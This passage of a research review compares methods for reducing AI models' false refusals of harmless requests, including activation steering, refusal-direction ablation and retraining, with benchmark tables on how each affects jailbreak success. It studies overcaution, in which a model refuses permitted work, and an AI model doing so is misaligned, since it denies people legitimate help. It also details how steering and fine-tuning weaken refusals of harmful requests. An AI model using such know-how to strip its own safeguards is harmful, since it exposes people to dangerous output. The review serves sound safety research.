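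target = a − α(a·u)u for harmless and pseudo-harmful requests

target = a + α(a·u)u for harmful requests

loss = 1 − cos(new activation, target)

Here u is the difference in means scaled to length 1. Requests that lie further along the refusal direction get larger shifts. Dabas and colleagues chose this rule after searching for the smallest shift that would make a model answer each falsely refused request. The size of that shift correlated at 0.63 with the request's position along the refusal direction. When they trained with the same shift for every request, the model produced nonsense.

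The best α for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 was only 0.0015, but ACTOR recomputes the targets before every update, so the shifts compound. If 500 updates each hit their target exactly, a harmless request's position along u would fall to about 47% of its original value (0.9985^500). Higher values of α quickly weakened refusals of harmful requests.

ACTOR needs a label for each training request but no example replies. Those labels aren't available once the model is in use, so the retrained layer has to learn something like a gate that treats harmful and harmless requests differently based on the text alone.

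Dabas and colleagues compared ACTOR with ordinary fine-tuning and three inference-time fixes on the same models. The table shows the average share of harmless requests answered across XSTest, OR-Bench, PHTest, OKTest and SCOPE. The harmful requests are plain requests from AdvBench. Their counts are calculated from the published percentages, assuming all 520 requests were used.

| Method | Llama 2 7B: harmless answered | Llama 2 7B: harmful answered | Gemma 7B: harmless answered | Gemma 7B: harmful answered |
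|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 2 | 71.8% | 31 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 81.3% | 5 | 72.5% | 30 |
| ACTOR | 90.7% | 5 | 77.0% | 39 |
| Self-CD | 82.6% | 22 | 75.6% | 67 |
| SCANS | 80.4% | 4 | 63.5% | 33 |
| Single vector ablation | 86.4% | 3 | 75.6% | 47 |

ACTOR reduced false refusals most on both Llama 2 and Gemma. On Llama 2, every method except Self-CD barely changed refusals of harmful requests. On Gemma, ACTOR lost fewer of these refusals than single vector ablation did. SCANS lost almost none but made false refusals more common. The results don't show a general advantage for retraining, because ordinary fine-tuning reduced false refusals less than single vector ablation did on both models.

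Some of ACTOR's lead may come from the set-up. Dabas and colleagues tried several values of α and reported the best results, and they trained on 25 requests from each of four of the five benchmarks. On OKTest, the benchmark they left out, Llama 2 answered 99% of requests with SCANS and 93.7% with ACTOR. ACTOR generalised well in another test, though. When its pseudo-harmful training requests came only from XSTest, it still answered 89.7% of harmless requests on average.

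Single vector ablation depended much more on its source data. When Dabas and colleagues computed the vector from OKTest instead of OR-Bench, Llama 2 answered only 63.9% of harmless requests, barely more than without a fix. This supports their point about brittleness, but it only measures how well the fix reduces false refusals. Neither study shows whether retraining or inference-time fixes resist jailbreaks better, because Dabas and colleagues didn't test jailbreaks, and FalseReject tested jailbreaks but no inference-time fixes.

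The FalseReject results also cannot be compared directly with Goyal and Daumé's steering results, because the models, attacks and starting levels all differ. A fair test would apply each kind of fix to a separate copy of the same chat model, adjust the fixes so that they reduce false refusals by the same amount, and run the same attacks on each version.

### When retraining weakens refusals

Fine-tuning can itself damage safety. Qi, Zeng and colleagues warned of this in a 2023 paper, *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* In 2024, He, Xia and Henderson studied how to identify the training examples that cause this damage despite their harmless content.

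A simplified model shows why training against false refusals carries this risk. Suppose a model refuses when the score w·h exceeds a threshold, where h is a request's activation and w is a list of weights. To make the model answer a pseudo-harmful request with activation p, a training step of size η changes w to w − ηp. The score of a harmful request with activation d then changes too:

(w − ηp)·d = w·d − η(p·d)

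If p and d have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.9, the harmful request's score falls 90% as much as the pseudo-harmful one's. Training on harmful examples with refusals raises the score again, but only for requests that resemble those examples. So retraining can weaken refusals of disguised requests for much the same reason that steering can. Its advantage over steering is that repeated training steps on both harmful and pseudo-harmful requests can find weights that separate the two.

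In *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe the same overlap in training, where teaching a model to refuse harmful requests causes false refusals. They retrained chat models to resist jailbreaks and added two measures against false refusals. One gives less weight to harmful training examples that resemble pseudo-harmful requests. The other teaches the model to refuse after the opening of a harmful reply instead of immediately. They compare their method only with other training methods, not with inference-time fixes.

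The table shows the effects of the two measures. The first two columns of figures are attack success rates, and the last is the false refusal rate on hard OR-Bench prompts.

| Model | Version | HarmBench | WildGuardTest | OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Original | 16.7% | 9.2% | 65.2% |
| | Retrained for safety | 11.7% | 6.4% | 74.7% |
| | With both measures | 11.3% | 8.2% | 41.7% |
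| Mistral 7B | Original | 55.4% | 37.3% | 14.5% |
| | Retrained for safety | 11.3% | 4.2% | 50.0% |
| | With both measures | 22.7% | 13.7% | 27.9% |

On Llama 3, the measures cut false refusals by 33 points with almost no loss of safety. On Mistral, they cut false refusals by 22 points but doubled attack success on HarmBench and tripled it on WildGuardTest, though Mistral stayed much safer than the original model. The second measure was also sensitive to its settings. Tripling the length of the harmful opening raised Mistral's attack success on HarmBench from 20.4% to 46.7%, but an even longer opening lowered it to 22.5%.

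The average attack success rate can also fall while one attack succeeds more often. Representation bending, one of the competing methods, cut Llama 3's average from 13.7% to 5.5%, but the success rate of the base64 attack rose from 14.6% to 25.4%. The method also raised the average false refusal rate to 76%.

The two teams disagree about whether training should change more than the first few tokens of a reply. Zhang, Xu and colleagues used KL divergence to compare fine-tuned models with their base models on 1,000 refusals. In two of three models, training on FalseReject changed predictions after the fifth token far more than the official chat training did, and they interpret this as deeper safety alignment. But the replies were refusals of FalseReject's harmless requests, which the training teaches models not to write, so some of the change may reflect that. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues'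 tests on Llama 3, safety training without the second measure made larger changes along the reply, and the resulting model also refused more harmless requests. Large changes beyond the first few tokens are therefore not enough to show that a model balances the two errors well.

### How the original training affects steering

A developer who steers a model starts with the refusal behavior that its training produced. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) studied how training affects refusal by training the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate example replies. The second was supervised fine-tuning on replies that also explain whether the request is safe. The third was ORPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. The researchers aimed to use the same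 data for all three, but ORPO needs pairs, so it used a different set of prompts.

Adding reasoning lowered false refusals on XSTest in all three models, from 59.6% to 42.8% in Llama, 36% to 0.8% in Gemma and 62.4% to 24% in Qwen. Attack success on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised requests, fell by 2.5 points in Llama and 5.6 in Gemma but rose by 1.3 in Qwen. These results give some independent support to FalseReject's approach, although refusals were counted by searching for phrases.

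Nguyen and colleagues then steered two of the models away from refusal. The next table shows false refusals on XSTest and attack success on 250 WildJailbreak prompts.

| Steering strength | Gemma with ORPO: false refusals | Gemma with ORPO: attack success | Qwen with supervised fine-tuning: false refusals | Qwen with supervised fine-tuning: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31.6% | 3.2% | 63.6% | 31.2% |
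| −5 | 28.8% | 3.6% | 58.0% | 32.8% |
| −10 | 24.8% | 4.0% | 54.4% | 33.2% |
| −15 | 21.6% | 5.2% | 49.2% | 35.2% |
| −20 | 20.4% | 4.0% | 44.0% | 39.6% |

When steering reduced false refusals by similar amounts, 10 points in Gemma and 9.2 in Qwen, attack success rose by 2 points in both. At the highest strength, attack success rose by much more in Qwen (8.4 points) than in Gemma (0.8 points), but steering also removed more of Qwen's false refusals. All these figures come from single runs, and 2 points is only five prompts. The two models also differ in both architecture and training method, so we can't tell from these results whether one training method makes a model safer to steer.

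Steering towards refusal at the highest strength, in the layers where the refusal direction was strongest, lowered attack success in Gemma by 8 points after supervised fine-tuning and by 18.8 points with the reasoning version. In Qwen, the order was reversed, with a drop of 27.2 points after supervised fine-tuning and 1.6 points with the reasoning version. Training affects how a model responds to steering, but the effect of a given method depends on the model. These tests measure how easily steering strengthens refusal, which may not predict how easily steering weakens it.

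### Conversations, later fine-tuning and new versions

The next table sets out the evidence for each meaning of durability. A dash means that the experiments discussed above include no such test.

| Situation | Prompt and decoding fixes | Activation fixes | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | Mixed results for Self-CD | Losses with five methods, gains reported for ELS | No loss found with FalseReject |
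| Long conversations | — | Short conversations with ELS and ALTSTEER | — |
| Later fine-tuning | — | — | — |
| New model version | One prompt fix raised false refusals on two of three newer models | Refusal directions change with training, but no test of an old vector on a new version | FalseReject data worked on five models |

Dabas and colleagues and Zhang, Chen and colleagues both leave multi-turn conversations to future work and say that no benchmark exists for false refusals in them. Even the tests of steering used conversations of only a few turns, so they provide little evidence about chats that last for hours.

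The lack of evidence on later fine-tuning matters to any company that lets customers train its models further. That training could undo FalseReject or ACTOR, since both work only by changing the weights. It could also undermine an inference-time fix, which would still run but on a model that represents requests differently. To test this, researchers would need to apply each fix, fine-tune the model on ordinary customer data and repeat the paired evaluation.

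Nguyen and colleagues offer indirect evidence about new versions. In all three models, each training method moved the refusal direction away from the base model's and from those of the other methods. In Gemma's late layers, the directions after supervised fine-tuning and ORPO had a cosine similarity of about 0.72. If a developer ablated the old direction in a model whose refusal direction had moved that far, an activation lying entirely along the new direction would keep 1 − 0.72², or 48%, of its component along it.

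With single vector ablation, the false-refusal vector computed before retraining may no longer be perpendicular to the retrained model's true-refusal vector, so ablating it could also remove justified refusals. Developers should therefore recompute the vectors for each version of the model, and probably retune the steering strength and any gate threshold.

Retraining doesn't carry over to a new version either, unless that version starts from the retrained weights. The developer can reuse the training data, as Zhang, Xu and colleagues did across three model families. But FalseReject's requests were selected because at least one of four older models refused them, and newer models may falsely refuse different requests.

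### Cost and reversibility

Retraining a small model can be quick. ACTOR took 4 minutes on one H100, a data-centre graphics processor, compared with 15 minutes for ordinary fine-tuning. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report an hour for their method on Llama 3 8B and 1.5 to 7.5 hours for five alternatives. Most steering vectors don't require training the model.

Unlike Self-CD and most activation fixes, retraining adds no computation per token. But a model retrained to reason before it answers writes more tokens, so it uses more compute per answer.

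Developers can switch off most inference-time fixes for a single product or request. To undo full retraining, they have to restore a saved copy of the old weights, and to offer both behaviours, they have to run two models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues' method falls in between because it trains LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights that developers can store separately and detach.

Customers of a closed model cannot use ACTOR or activation fixes. Whoever applies a fix has to repeat the paired evaluation for each new version, and because ACTOR trains quickly, the evaluation may well take longer than the training.
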